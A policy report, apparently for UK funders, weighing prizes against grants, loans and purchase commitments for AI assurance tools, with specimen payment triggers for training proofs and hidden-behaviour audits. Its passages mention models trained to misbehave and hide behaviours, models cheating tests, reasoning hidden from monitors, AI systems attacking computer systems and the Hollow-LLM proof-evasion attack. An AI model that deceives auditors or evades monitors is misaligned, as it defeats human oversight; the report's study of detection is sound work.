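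The opposite is true for the British government. Freeman and Groom report that its inflation-linked bonds paid around 2% a year above inflation in June 2026. A start-up may pay ten times that. Every year of delay therefore makes a prize more expensive for DSIT relative to a grant, because the teams have to borrow at higher rates than DSIT could.

### What AI research agents change

A team spends part of its budget on people who decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. AI models can now do part of this job very cheaply. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The models and experts designed experiments, which a separate AI agent coded and ran, so the test measured judgement rather than programming skill. Each was limited to 40 hours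 on a single AI chip.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, so it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Most of the difference was the cost of the expert's time.

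Savings like these would reduce C, but they would not by themselves favour prizes over grants. If each team's cost fell from £1 million to £500,000, DSIT could halve both the prize and the grants, and the prize would still cost 58% more. But if agents let the teams finish in one year instead of three, investors would wait less time for their money, and the prize would cost only about 17% more.

Cheaper research would also attract more entrants to a prize that DSIT had already announced. If C fell to £500,000 and the prize stayed at £10.1 million, up to eleven teams would find it worth entering, and the chance that at least one succeeded would rise to 96%. But DSIT's expected payout would be £9.7 million, compared with £3.5 million for a prize of £5.1 million, which would attract four teams. Because research costs are changing so quickly, DSIT should not promise a sum worked out two years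 earlier, such as the £10 million suggested in 2024.

The effect of agents on q is harder to predict. Agents raise a team's chance of building the tool, but its rivals can use them too. If all four teams were certain to succeed, each would still have only a 25% chance of winning. A team gains an advantage only from something its rivals lack, such as access to real patient records or a better idea.

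The evidence on ideas is mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the agents' official submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, which weakens this as evidence against the agents. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, asked six leading models to propose experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but Kanke could not show that the models' own rankings were a better guide than running the first experiment they wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models often found the right direction but did much worse at turning it into a specific approach.

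A prize suits these strengths and weaknesses fairly well, since the funder chooses the problem and the agents can work towards a definite target. The target has to be clear, though, because a vague prize would lose some of the benefit of cheap AI labour. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from slightly above the expert level to about half of it. The experts could see the scoring method, so this comparison put the models at a disadvantage.

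Agents may also make grants harder to award. If a model can write a convincing proposal for a few pounds, DSIT learns less about the team from a well-written application. DSIT could use AI to read the applications, but models are not yet dependable judges. Anthropic describes a benchmark, TASTE, of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. *TASTE* reports that models agreed with the experts' choices less often than other human researchers did. In response to a reader's objection, a reply confirmed that the humans, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements, and that they agreed more often than chance only after doing so. Choosing the best proposal is therefore hard for people too, which strengthens the case for paying on results.

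Agents should let some smaller teams enter, because £500,000 is easier to raise than £1 million, but they won't remove large companies' advantage. An AI developer can use its own models without paying the retail price, and it already has chips to run the experiments on. The savings in *TasteVal* also don't apply to the whole cost of an assurance tool. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, reliable scoring that needed only one chip. A team building a model check would also have to negotiate access to commercial models, persuade auditors to try the tool and meet legal requirements for handling patient data.

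### Combining grants and prizes

The 2024 proposal combined seed grants for early work with payouts for finished results. Clancy and colleagues support dividing the work this way, because grants can fund early exploration that no firm would risk for a prize alone, and a prize can then encourage someone to turn the discoveries into a finished product. They also warn that a prize adds little if existing grants already pay for plenty of work on the same goal.

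DSIT could also combine grants with a prize, paying each of the four teams £500,000 at the start and offering a prize to cover the rest. Each team would have only £500,000 of its own at stake, so a prize of £5.1 million would be enough. The grants would cost £2 million and the expected payout would be worth £3.2 million today, for a total of £5.2 million, compared with £4 million for grants alone and £6.3 million for the full prize. A start-up would need to raise half as much as it would under the full prize.

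This arrangement still discourages weak teams if they have to do the work. A team with a 10% chance of building the check would get £500,000 upfront and a chance at a prize, worth £200,000 to it today, which together don't cover the £1 million cost. But the team might take the grant, do very little and never submit an entry. DSIT would have to choose teams carefully and check on their progress, which is work the prize was supposed to save.

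A loan could be cheaper if the teams repaid it. If DSIT lent each team £1 million at 3% a year, the prize could fall to £6.4 million, because the teams would no longer need expensive capital. The expected payout would be worth £4 million today, the same as the grants. But at least three of the four teams will not win, and a start-up that has spent its loan on a failed project may be unable to repay it, which would make the loan in effect a grant. Loans suit established companies with other income better than they suit the start-ups that have the most trouble raising money.

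Milestone payments are another compromise, because they give a team some of its money sooner without paying for work that produces nothing. Clancy and colleagues credit NASA's milestone payments with helping companies with less capital, including SpaceX, develop private spacecraft.

### How large the prize should be

DSIT could set the prize by estimating what the work will cost, as in the example with the £10.1 million prize. To do this, it would need to know the teams' costs, their chances of success, their cost of capital and the number of rivals, and it will not know most of these. It can ask the teams, but they have a reason to exaggerate their costs and understate their chances. If DSIT believed each team would spend £2 million when the real figure was £1 million, it would offer twice as much as it needed to.

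The other method is to set the prize at the result's estimated value to society. Suppose again that patients, hospitals and insurers would gain £15 million from the check. DSIT could offer a £15 million prize without knowing the teams' costs, and the teams would decide whether the work was worth doing.

But a prize of that size would attract too many teams. If each team's costs are again £1 million, seven would find it worthwhile to enter. The seventh would raise the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, from 82% to 87%. At the government's 3% discount rate, that increase is worth about £610,000 to society, less than the £1 million the team would spend. The team would still enter because much of its expected winnings comes from cases where a rival would otherwise have won the prize. In this example, five teams would be best. The value to society is therefore better treated as a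 ceiling on the prize, and the estimated cost as a floor.

The value is also hard to know in advance. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001), who compared government rewards with patents and copyright, say a main difficulty with rewards is getting the information needed to set them. One option they consider is basing the reward on sales, much as an advance market commitment does. For the model check, this would count only the people who used it, even though a single use might protect thousands of patients.

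Shavell and van Ypersele favour a system that lets inventors choose between a reward and intellectual property rights. If they take the reward, anyone may use the invention. For the model check, the winner could take DSIT's money and make the tool free for every auditor, or refuse the money and sell the tool. A firm with a profitable product, such as an AI firewall, would probably keep its rights, and DSIT would keep the prize money. A firm whose tool was valuable to patients but hard to sell would take the money. DSIT would still have to choose the sum, but setting it somewhat too low would do less harm, because a team that expected good sales would have a reason to build the tool anyway.

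## Choosing between prizes, milestone payments and purchase commitments

Once DSIT has a sum in mind, it has to decide what a team must do to collect the money and what happens to it if nobody does. The forms of pull funding differ on both points, so they suit different technologies.

### What each form commits the funder to

Clancy and colleagues list 15 ways to fund innovation, five of which pay for results. The table gives the usual terms, although a contract can change them.

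| Form | What triggers payment | Who gets the money | When the funder's duty ends | If nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute prize | An entry meets a fixed technical target | Usually the first team to meet it | When the funder pays, or at the deadline | The funder keeps the prize money |
| Relative prize | An entry beats the others | The top-ranked team or teams | When the funder pays the winner | The funder pays for the best entry, however poor, unless the rules set a minimum |
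| Milestone payments | A team reaches an agreed intermediate result | Each team that reaches it under the agreement | After the last milestone, or when a team misses one and the agreement ends | The funder loses what it paid for earlier milestones |
| Advance market commitment | Someone buys a product that meets the specification | Any supplier whose product qualifies | When the fund runs out or the offer expires | The funder keeps the money, but may have had to hold it ready for years |
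| Per-unit subsidy | A firm makes or sells a unit of an eligible product | Every eligible maker or buyer | When the funder closes the scheme or reaches a cap | The funder pays nothing |

The two kinds of prize can give opposite results for the same entries. Suppose DSIT holds a contest for software that spots AI agents doing something malicious. To use invented numbers, the best entry catches 71% of planted attacks, but banks would want at least 95%. DSIT would pay nothing if it had offered an absolute prize for reaching 95%, but with a relative prize it would have to pay for software that no bank would use. A funder can also combine the two. DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle in its Grand Challenge, but the vehicle had to complete a desert course.

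Advance market commitments and per-unit subsidies both reward sales, but a commitment has a fixed budget. A promise of £50,000 towards each of the first 200 model checks can cost DSIT no more than £10 million. An uncapped subsidy of £50,000 would cost £1 billion if auditors carried out 20,000 checks. Clancy and colleagues think per-unit subsidies suit products with a commercial market, where customers pay part of the cost. Their example is an American tax credit for each kilowatt-hour of renewable electricity. An assurance tool would suit a per-unit subsidy only once it worked and had some customers. If the government will be the main customer, an ordinary procurement contract may be better, because the government, as the user, can write the requirements.

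Milestone payments cost the funder money even when a project fails, but they reward early discoveries that help everyone. For example, the first team to run a privacy-preserving check on a small model would show its rivals that the approach works, but an absolute prize would pay that team nothing if a rival then finished first. Passing a milestone also gives private investors some evidence that a team can deliver.

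### Three questions for the funder

Clancy and colleagues suggest that a funder first ask whether it can state the problem it wants people to work on, specify a solution in terms that someone could verify, and identify the most capable teams before work begins.

Specifying a solution is harder than stating a problem. A funder could give grants for work on pandemic preparedness without saying much more. To pay on results, it would need a specific target, such as a universal vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. With a vaguer target, the funder could save money by claiming that a successful team had fallen short, and a court might have trouble deciding who was right. Teams would expect this and invest less.

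For funders that can state the problem, the next table shows which mechanisms Clancy and colleagues consider viable in each case. It also shows which they expect to be most efficient, because those mechanisms use more of what the funder knows.

| Can specify a solution? | Can identify capable teams? | Expected to be most efficient | Also viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Relative prize | Field building (training people and creating shared resources), R&D tax credit |
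| No | Yes | Coordinated research programme, research joint venture, R&D contract | Field building, R&D tax credit, grant to a chosen researcher, in-house research |
| Yes | No | Absolute prize, milestone payments, advance market commitment, per-unit subsidy | Field building, R&D tax credit, relative prize |
| Yes | Yes | Procurement contract, grant for a specific project, loan | Everything in the rows above |

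Most pull funding therefore suits a funder that can specify a solution but can't identify the best teams.

Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as an example of a known problem without a known solution. They write that a government may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. This rules out absolute prizes, milestone payments, advance market commitments and per-unit subsidies. Relative prizes remain an option, because a funder can sometimes tell which of two entries is better without knowing how good an entry needs to be. In the contest to spot malicious agents, DSIT could rank the two entries without knowing what a bank would accept.

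Puzzlingly, their table lists a relative prize as viable for a funder that can't specify a solution and doesn't know the best teams, but not for one that can't specify a solution and does know them. A funder that knows the best teams might not need a contest, but it could still run one. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that the answers to their questions are matters of degree, and they leave it to future research to test whether funders who follow the framework get better results.

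### Four assurance technologies

"AI safety" is too broad for a single answer, because a device that reports what a chip is doing is much easier to specify than a method for making AI systems trustworthy. The answers below are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Technology | Can DSIT state the problem? | Can it specify a solution? | Can it identify capable teams? | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
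| Verification of computing workloads | Yes | Yes, for individual devices | Yes, but there are very few | Grants to build up the field, then a prize for a prototype |
| Secure data-centre hardware | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Milestone payments to vetted firms, then a purchase commitment |
| Interpretability tools | Yes | Only for particular tasks | Partly | Short prizes for those tasks, grants for the rest |
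| Alignment methods | Broadly | No, except for narrow parts | Partly | Research contracts, with some relative prizes |

### Verifying what AI chips are doing

If several countries agree to limit the training of very powerful AI systems, each will want to know whether the others are complying, but none will want foreign inspectors to learn its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In one possible scheme, the countries would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a separate data centre that all sides had checked, where they could analyse sensitive information without revealing it. Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example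 that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

Delaney considers this probably the most promising area for AI safety prizes, because some devices would clearly be useful and engineers can specify them in detail. One example is a device that would convert a data centre so that it could run finished AI models but not train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a set number of these devices, or offer a prize for a working prototype that met cost and quality targets.

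A prototype prize looks safer than a purchase commitment for now. Data-centre owners have little reason to install a device that restricts what they can do with their chips, unless a law or treaty requires it. If DSIT promised to buy 10,000 devices and no agreement followed, it would have to store them unused. A small purchase could still make sense if the government used the devices itself. Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* proposes experiments on national computers such as Isambard and in Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres.

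Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on AI verification, and acknowledges this interest. Milton estimates that there are fewer than a dozen verification projects worldwide, with about 15 full-time engineers working on them. Total spending so far on technical research aimed at international coordination is less than £15 million. Milton asks for early grants, a verification team inside AISI, and joint experiments with AI companies and other governments, but not for prizes.

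There are so few teams that DSIT could talk to all of them before deciding whom to fund, which favours grants. But a prize could attract people DSIT would never think to approach, and the best person for the job might be one of them, such as a chip designer who has never worked on AI policy. Clancy and colleagues say that choosing teams directly works only if a pool of capable people already exists, and that field building may have to come first if it doesn't. Fifteen engineers are a very small pool for a prize as well, so grants would be a sensible start. They need not be large by government standards, since a £10 million programme would equal at least two-thirds of all spending worldwide so far, on Milton's figures.

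A prize could follow when more teams were ready to compete. By then DSIT might also have a better test. Milton suggests that AISI try to fool a verification system by disguising the training of a new model as the ordinary use of an existing one. If AISI's experts repeatedly failed, DSIT would have good evidence that a prototype deserved the prize.

### Secure data-centre hardware

A year after co-writing the British proposal, Kraprayoon (2025) wrote a memo for the US government, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, that recommended matching the form of funding to the maturity of the technology. Basic research would get fast grants. Advance market commitments would be for areas with clear technical milestones, such as secure environments that cover a whole cluster of chips. These environments are meant to protect large AI models, which can be trained on thousands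 of chips working together and which a thief who gets into the system may be able to copy.

The memo gives pull funding a smaller role than the British proposal did. Its main funding recommendation is a research consortium in which AI companies would provide computing power and access to their models. Even for secure clusters, Kraprayoon would combine purchase commitments with focused research organisations, teams set up to solve one technical problem. This may not be a change of mind, since the two plans are for different governments, but it suggests that purchase commitments suit only some of the thirty or so technologies on the British list.

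Secure hardware passes the first two parts of the test fairly well. DSIT could ask for a system that trains a model on 10,000 chips, slows training by no more than 5%, and prevents testers with an administrator's password from copying the model. (These figures are illustrative.) DSIT could also identify many of the capable teams, since few companies design advanced AI chips or run large data centres.

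An open prize would also be awkward because testing whether the hardware could resist a hostile government would require experts who know how such governments attack, and much of that knowledge is secret. Clancy and colleagues recommend in-house research, joint ventures or contracts with carefully vetted teams for sensitive work, and Delaney also thinks public prizes are a poor fit. DSIT could instead choose several vetted suppliers and pay each one for a design, a prototype and a working cluster.

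A purchase commitment could then help with the next problem, finding customers. Kraprayoon argues that protection against state hackers takes years to develop, and that companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand. The top-up might not need to be large, because an AI company that has spent hundreds of millions of pounds on a model already has a good reason to pay to protect it.

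### Interpretability tools and the risk of backing one method

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes supporting it with prizes and advance market commitments, among other things. Government agencies could also be a "buyer of first resort", an early customer for interpretability software. When buying AI systems for important uses, they would favour those that people could understand best.

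These proposals need a way to measure interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that standard measures may be premature and that it is currently difficult to rank systems by interpretability. Until that changes, an agency could buy interpretability software it found useful, but it couldn't write a general specification for "an interpretable model" and promise to pay whoever met it.

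Research methods also change quickly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a large shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them down into parts that people could interpret. By December 2026 the team was focusing more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a year earlier that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

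One popular tool for the older programme was the sparse autoencoder, a second model that researchers train to separate the first model's activity into simple features. It was based on the theory that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, so researchers have to untangle them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the main evidence for this theory, some of which Cammarata helped produce. In a preliminary study of one language model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job when their positive and negative activity was counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis.

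Some evidence suggests that individual neurons are useful without a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

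Suppose DSIT had promised £10 million in 2024 for the first sparse autoencoder to explain 95% of a large model's activity, with a deadline at the end of 2028. Testers could measure the result, and a team might still achieve it, but DSIT would be paying for progress on a method many researchers had left behind. If it withdrew the offer, teams that had spent two years on the problem would not recover their costs, and others would be slower to trust DSIT's next promise. With a research contract, DSIT could agree a new plan with the team.

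Delaney raises the same concern, pointing to the decline of sparse autoencoders, but still thinks some interpretability problems suit prizes because progress on them is easy to verify. The prize should set a task that any method can attempt. In one such task, researchers train a model to misbehave, and the entrant has to discover what is wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. AI agents did better with the tool than with the methods it was compared against, and could succeed even without seeing the data used to train the misbehaving model. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons also helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviour. Either approach could win a prize for this task, as could a method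 that doesn't examine the model's internals.

A task can become outdated too. A 2024 prize for detecting misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning would have lost some of its value as models learned to reason without writing, even though entrants could have used any method. A prize for finding planted behaviour could also lose value if planted behaviour turned out to be much easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident.

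DSIT could reserve the right to cancel an outdated prize, but teams would want a larger prize to make up for the risk. The four equal teams in the earlier example needed a £10.1 million prize for a three-year project. If they thought there was a 20% chance each year that DSIT would cancel, the offer would have a 51% chance of lasting three years, and the prize would have to rise to £19.7 million. For a one-year project, it would have to rise from £7.0 million to £8.8 million. So interpretability prizes should be for short projects, which also fits the 6 to 18 months that Lindsey gives as the team's medium term.

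### Alignment methods

Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and Clancy and colleagues see the same difficulty with AI safety in general. Kraprayoon does not discuss alignment prizes but prefers fast grants for basic research, which also suggests that prizes are a poor fit for alignment.

Delaney suggests relative prizes instead, such as an annual award or regular prizes for the best alignment papers at major conferences. Judges can award these without defining success, but they still have to rank the entries. That is easy if every entry has a score, and hard if one team offers a new training method and another a theory of why models deceive people. Expert judges could compare them, but this would take a lot of their time, and entrants might learn to write papers that impress the judges instead of solving the problem.

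Delaney would consider limiting such prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, since academics and non-profit researchers would care more about the money. Clancy and colleagues think academics would probably respond less than firms to commercial rewards. Both could be right, because a best-paper award, unlike a subsidy on sales, also brings prestige.

Some narrow parts of the problem are easier to specify, such as AI control, which is research on limiting the harm that a misaligned system could do. Delaney imagines a contest in which teams use a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one that researchers have trained to misbehave. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of malicious actions within a fixed limit on computing power. DSIT could offer an absolute prize for meeting that standard. The winner might still fail against a model that misbehaved in a way the researchers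 hadn't planned, so DSIT would get a useful safeguard but wouldn't have solved alignment.

For most alignment research, a coordinated programme seems better than a prize. A programme manager could fund several approaches, stop the ones that weren't working and move the money elsewhere. DSIT would pay for failures as well as successes, but it wouldn't have to guess what success would look like.

### Much larger prizes and purchase commitments

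In 2026, several people interested in AI safety proposed far larger payouts than DSIT's £50 million. They expected many donations from people who had made money in AI, and wanted a way to spend them that didn't depend on a few grant-makers.

Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment". In place of a technical specification, a diverse panel of safety researchers would award the prize only if they agreed, with high certainty, that someone had succeeded. Delaney doubts that this is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Few investors would also back a team for years when the prize depended on a future panel's opinion and might have to be divided among hundreds of contributors.

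A reader of Delaney's post suggested a $1 billion scheme that would reward smaller steps. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would decide who had done most to make things go well in that year, and each jury would award $10 million. The first would meet one year later and the last ten years later, so good work that was overlooked at first could still win money. Because the prize is relative, nobody has to define success in advance, but researchers would have to guess what future juries would value. The reader accepted that the scheme's success would depend on choosing the juries and getting them to explain what they would count.

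Other supporters of pull funding want a prize of $100 million or more for a difficult safety problem with a clear criterion for success. Naming a suitable problem has been harder for them than arguing for the prize. One objection is that AI research agents may already be able to work on any problem that can be scored precisely enough for a prize, so a much smaller prize might be enough.

Under a proposed advance market commitment for safety tools, donors would top up the price when AI companies bought interpretability software, outside audits or secure computing that met a specification. For secure computing, this is close to what Kraprayoon recommended. For interpretability, a specification would be hard to write because there are no agreed measures. The market is also small, because there are few leading AI companies and some build their own tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who worked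 at Anthropic, released the code for training their tool, along with trained versions for popular open models. Donors could end up subsidising tools that companies can make themselves.

For audit tools, it would be better to subsidise purchases by auditors, regulators or insurers, who have more reason than the audited company to want a thorough check.

Delaney thinks clear criteria and independent judges could help a prize funded by AI company employees avoid some of the suspicion attached to their money. These safeguards would not stop the prize from drawing researchers away from more important work, which is another problem Delaney identifies. This risk is greater when the prize is large and the field is small. If someone offered $100 million for a verification device, most of the 15 engineers in Milton's estimate would probably start working on it, and a badly chosen target could set the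 field back several years even if nobody won.

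## Writing the technical condition that triggers payment

A target is badly chosen if a team can hit it without producing what the funder wanted. Delaney warns that people will exploit a large prize if its winning conditions are bad. Clancy and colleagues describe a milder mistake, where the target includes the right result but is so broad that most of the results the funder pays for are far from the right one.

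Suppose DSIT offers £10 million for "a tool that proves that a model's training data contained no patient records". This is more specific than most research grants, but a team still couldn't tell whether it had won. The wording doesn't specify what counts as a patient record, how large the model is, how certain the proof has to be, or how long the tool may take to produce it.

### The parts of a trigger

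A complete trigger has seven parts. The last column shows what could happen to the model check if DSIT left one out.

| Part | What DSIT has to settle | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement the tool must establish | A team proves that a file contains no patient records, but not that the developer trained the model on that file |
| Systems | The kinds and sizes of model the tool must work on | The tool works only on a model far smaller than any commercial one |
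| Metric and threshold | What testers measure, and the score that wins | Two experts measure the same entry differently and disagree about whether it won |
| Limits on error, cost and speed | How often the tool may be wrong, and what one check may cost | The tool is always right, but one check costs more than the model |
| Access | What the tool and its user may see | The tool needs information that no developer will share |
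| Adversary | Who may try to fool the tool, and how | Honest developers pass, and so do dishonest ones |
| Expiry | When the offer ends, and which models it covers by then | DSIT pays for a tool that checks models nobody still uses |

Limits on error have to cover both missed bad models and false alarms about good ones. A tool could meet a limit on misses alone by flagging every model, or a limit on false alarms alone by flagging none.

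The access a tool needs affects who can use it afterwards. Any customer can use a tool that needs only a model's answers, but one that needs the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) works only if the developer cooperates. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access as the required level of confidence rises, including access to training processes, records of computing use and staff for interviews.

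Tightening one part of a trigger can make another part more expensive to meet. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for proving that an AI company ran the model it advertised. To save money, the system checks only a random sample of the computation. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, a sample of k pieces misses all of it with probability (1 − σ)^k. Song's default threshold for σ is 0.5, so a company could skip just under half the work on every answer and still pass. Even this threshold requires 315 samples, because Song allows for a cheater who retries an enormous number of times. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples and make the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

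Song acknowledges this and lists other kinds of cheating the system doesn't cover. If DSIT asked only for "proof that the company ran the advertised model", each team would choose its own σ, and the easiest choice would leave the largest gap.

### Why a vehicle or a vaccine is easier to specify

DARPA's judges could watch a driverless vehicle finish the desert course. Researchers testing a vaccine can count how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. But if DSIT wants a tool that finds hidden behaviour in commercial models, it can't check the tool's answers on those models, because nobody knows the right answers.

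UK AISI had this difficulty with a monitor that looks for AI models cheating in its tests. Staff refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by trying it on cases that people had identified by hand. They warn that the monitor's counts are a minimum. Suppose, for example, that people had found 50 cases and the monitor caught 45 of them, or 90%. If people had missed another 50 subtler cases and the monitor caught only 10 of those, its real detection rate would be 55%.

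A funder can avoid this by asking for a mathematical proof, which a third party can check, or by planting the problem, so that the funder already knows the answer.

AI technology also changes faster than a contest runs. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described cryptographic checks of a model's answers as thousands of times slower than producing the answers. By November, two systems were less than 100 times slower. If DSIT had announced a three-year prize in February for a system less than 500 times slower, it could have had to pay within nine months for work that people were already doing.

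Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their models and the software around them. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A trigger needs an expiry date for the same reason. It should also let the testers choose recent models shortly before the test, within limits that DSIT announces at the start.

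### Specimen trigger: proving what a developer trained a model on

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways left open which fact about a model their £10 million prize should cover. The easiest fact to prove is now that an answer came from a particular model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, software for making such proofs. A company publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes its model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove that each answer came from the model with those weights. Anthropic has released the software, so DSIT has little reason to offer £10 million for another way to make these proofs.

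Proofs about training are further behind. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving one step of fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Those figures are for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

Proving that a developer trained a large model from scratch on particular data is not yet feasible. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving the operations covered by a proof of training took 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, proving a trillion tokens one batch after another would take about 8,000 years. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter. At three minutes a step, a run of 1,000 steps would take 50 hours to prove.

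The illustrative trigger below therefore covers a medical chatbot fine-tuned from an existing model. Its figures do not come from the 2024 proposal.

| Part | Illustrative term for the £10 million prize |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer made this model by fine-tuning a named base model on this sealed dataset, and no document in the dataset matches a record on the tester's list under a published matching rule |
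| Systems | Two base models that DSIT chooses, each using at least 30 billion parameters for every token, with all of them open to change during fine-tuning |
| Metric and threshold | The chance that a false proof passes is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per attempt |
| Other errors | The tool produces a valid proof for each of ten honest runs, and the model scores within 2 percentage points of a normally fine-tuned one on two named tests |
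| Cost and speed | Making the proof takes at most 100 times as long as fine-tuning with standard software on the same chips, and checking it takes at most ten minutes on an ordinary computer |
| Access | The tool may see everything the developer has, but its proofs reveal nothing about the weights or data beyond the claim, even after a million proofs |
| Adversary | A developer who controls its own computers, chooses the data and can retry |
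| Expiry | 24 months after the announcement |

The required model size is ambitious for proofs of training but not for proofs of answers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved answers from a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, but each token uses only 16.15 billion of them. This difference is why the specimen counts the parameters in use. In *zkLLMPoT*, increasing model size 104-fold made proving take only 8.3 times as long. If that trend continued, the 512-token test would take just over three minutes for a 30-billion-parameter model.

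Limiting the overhead to 100 times the original computing cost would be a tenfold improvement for training proofs. If the computing for a fine-tuning run costs £500 (an invented figure), proving it would cost at most £50,000, compared with £500,000 today. Proofs of answers improved more than tenfold during 2026, so reaching this limit within two years seems hard but possible.

The limit is meaningless unless DSIT also specifies what the overhead is measured against and how much each proof must cover. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times, and Song gives 71 to 93. Solberg reports 41 to 50 for *Sable*, but compares the proof with *Sable*'s own software for running the model, which takes 2.7 times as long to process a prompt as a standard alternative. Against the faster software, the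 same proof would have a higher overhead. A *Sable* proof also covers a whole reply, while a FlashProve proof covers one token by default.

The limit on false proofs is about one in 10³⁰. *Sable* already does slightly better, at 2⁻¹⁰³. With a limit this strict, a cheat who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still have at most a one in 69 billion chance of success. Trial runs could not confirm such a small probability, so the team would have to supply a mathematical argument for other experts to check. The software could still have a bug. FlashProve's developers have a computer-checked proof of the protocol, but the programs that carry it out have been tested but not proved correct. The testers should therefore attack the software as well as read the mathematics.

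The secrecy term covers a million proofs because each proof can leak a little information about the weights. *Sable* does not fully hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them. Solberg therefore recommends it for models whose weights are already public. If DSIT required only that no single proof reveal the weights, a system with the same weakness could win.

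The condition includes an accuracy term because these systems replace a model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove things about but changes the model slightly. *Sable*'s version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its versions of two others scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower on standard tests. Without a limit on lost accuracy, a team could win with a method that badly degraded the model.

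The claim needs the most careful wording. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a company could advertise a large model, choose its secret weights so that most of the model did no useful work, and still produce valid proofs while paying to run only a small one. The cryptography correctly proved that the answer was consistent with the advertised design and the sealed weights, but customers might assume it also proved that a large model had done the work. A funder that cared about this would have to require a proof tied to a particular model that someone had already examined.

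The specimen claim has gaps too. A developer could reword a patient's record so that it no longer matched the list, and the chatbot would still learn the diagnosis. A broader matching rule would catch some reworded records but also reject legitimate documents. The claim also doesn't cover what the base model learned before fine-tuning. DSIT would be paying for a proof that the developer did not fine-tune on recognisable copies of particular records, and should describe the prize that way.

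### Specimen trigger: finding planted behaviour

Suppose DSIT also wants a tool that can find hidden behaviour in an unfamiliar model. *AuditBench* (2026) shows one way to build the test. It uses 56 language models that were given hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and trained not to confess to them. It measures how well an AI agent can find the behaviours with different tools.

These terms are again an illustration.

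1. The tool receives a model and returns either "nothing found" or one description of a hidden behaviour, in no more than 100 words.
2. The testers prepare 800 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from at least three families. They plant a different behaviour in each of 400, and fine-tune the other 400 on harmless material.
3. The tool scores a detection if a judge who sees only its description can pick the planted behaviour from a list of 20.
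4. The tool may miss at most 23 of the 400 planted behaviours and raise at most 8 false alarms on the 400 clean models.
5. The testers use four training methods to plant the behaviours, with 100 models for each method. The tool may miss at most 12 in any group.
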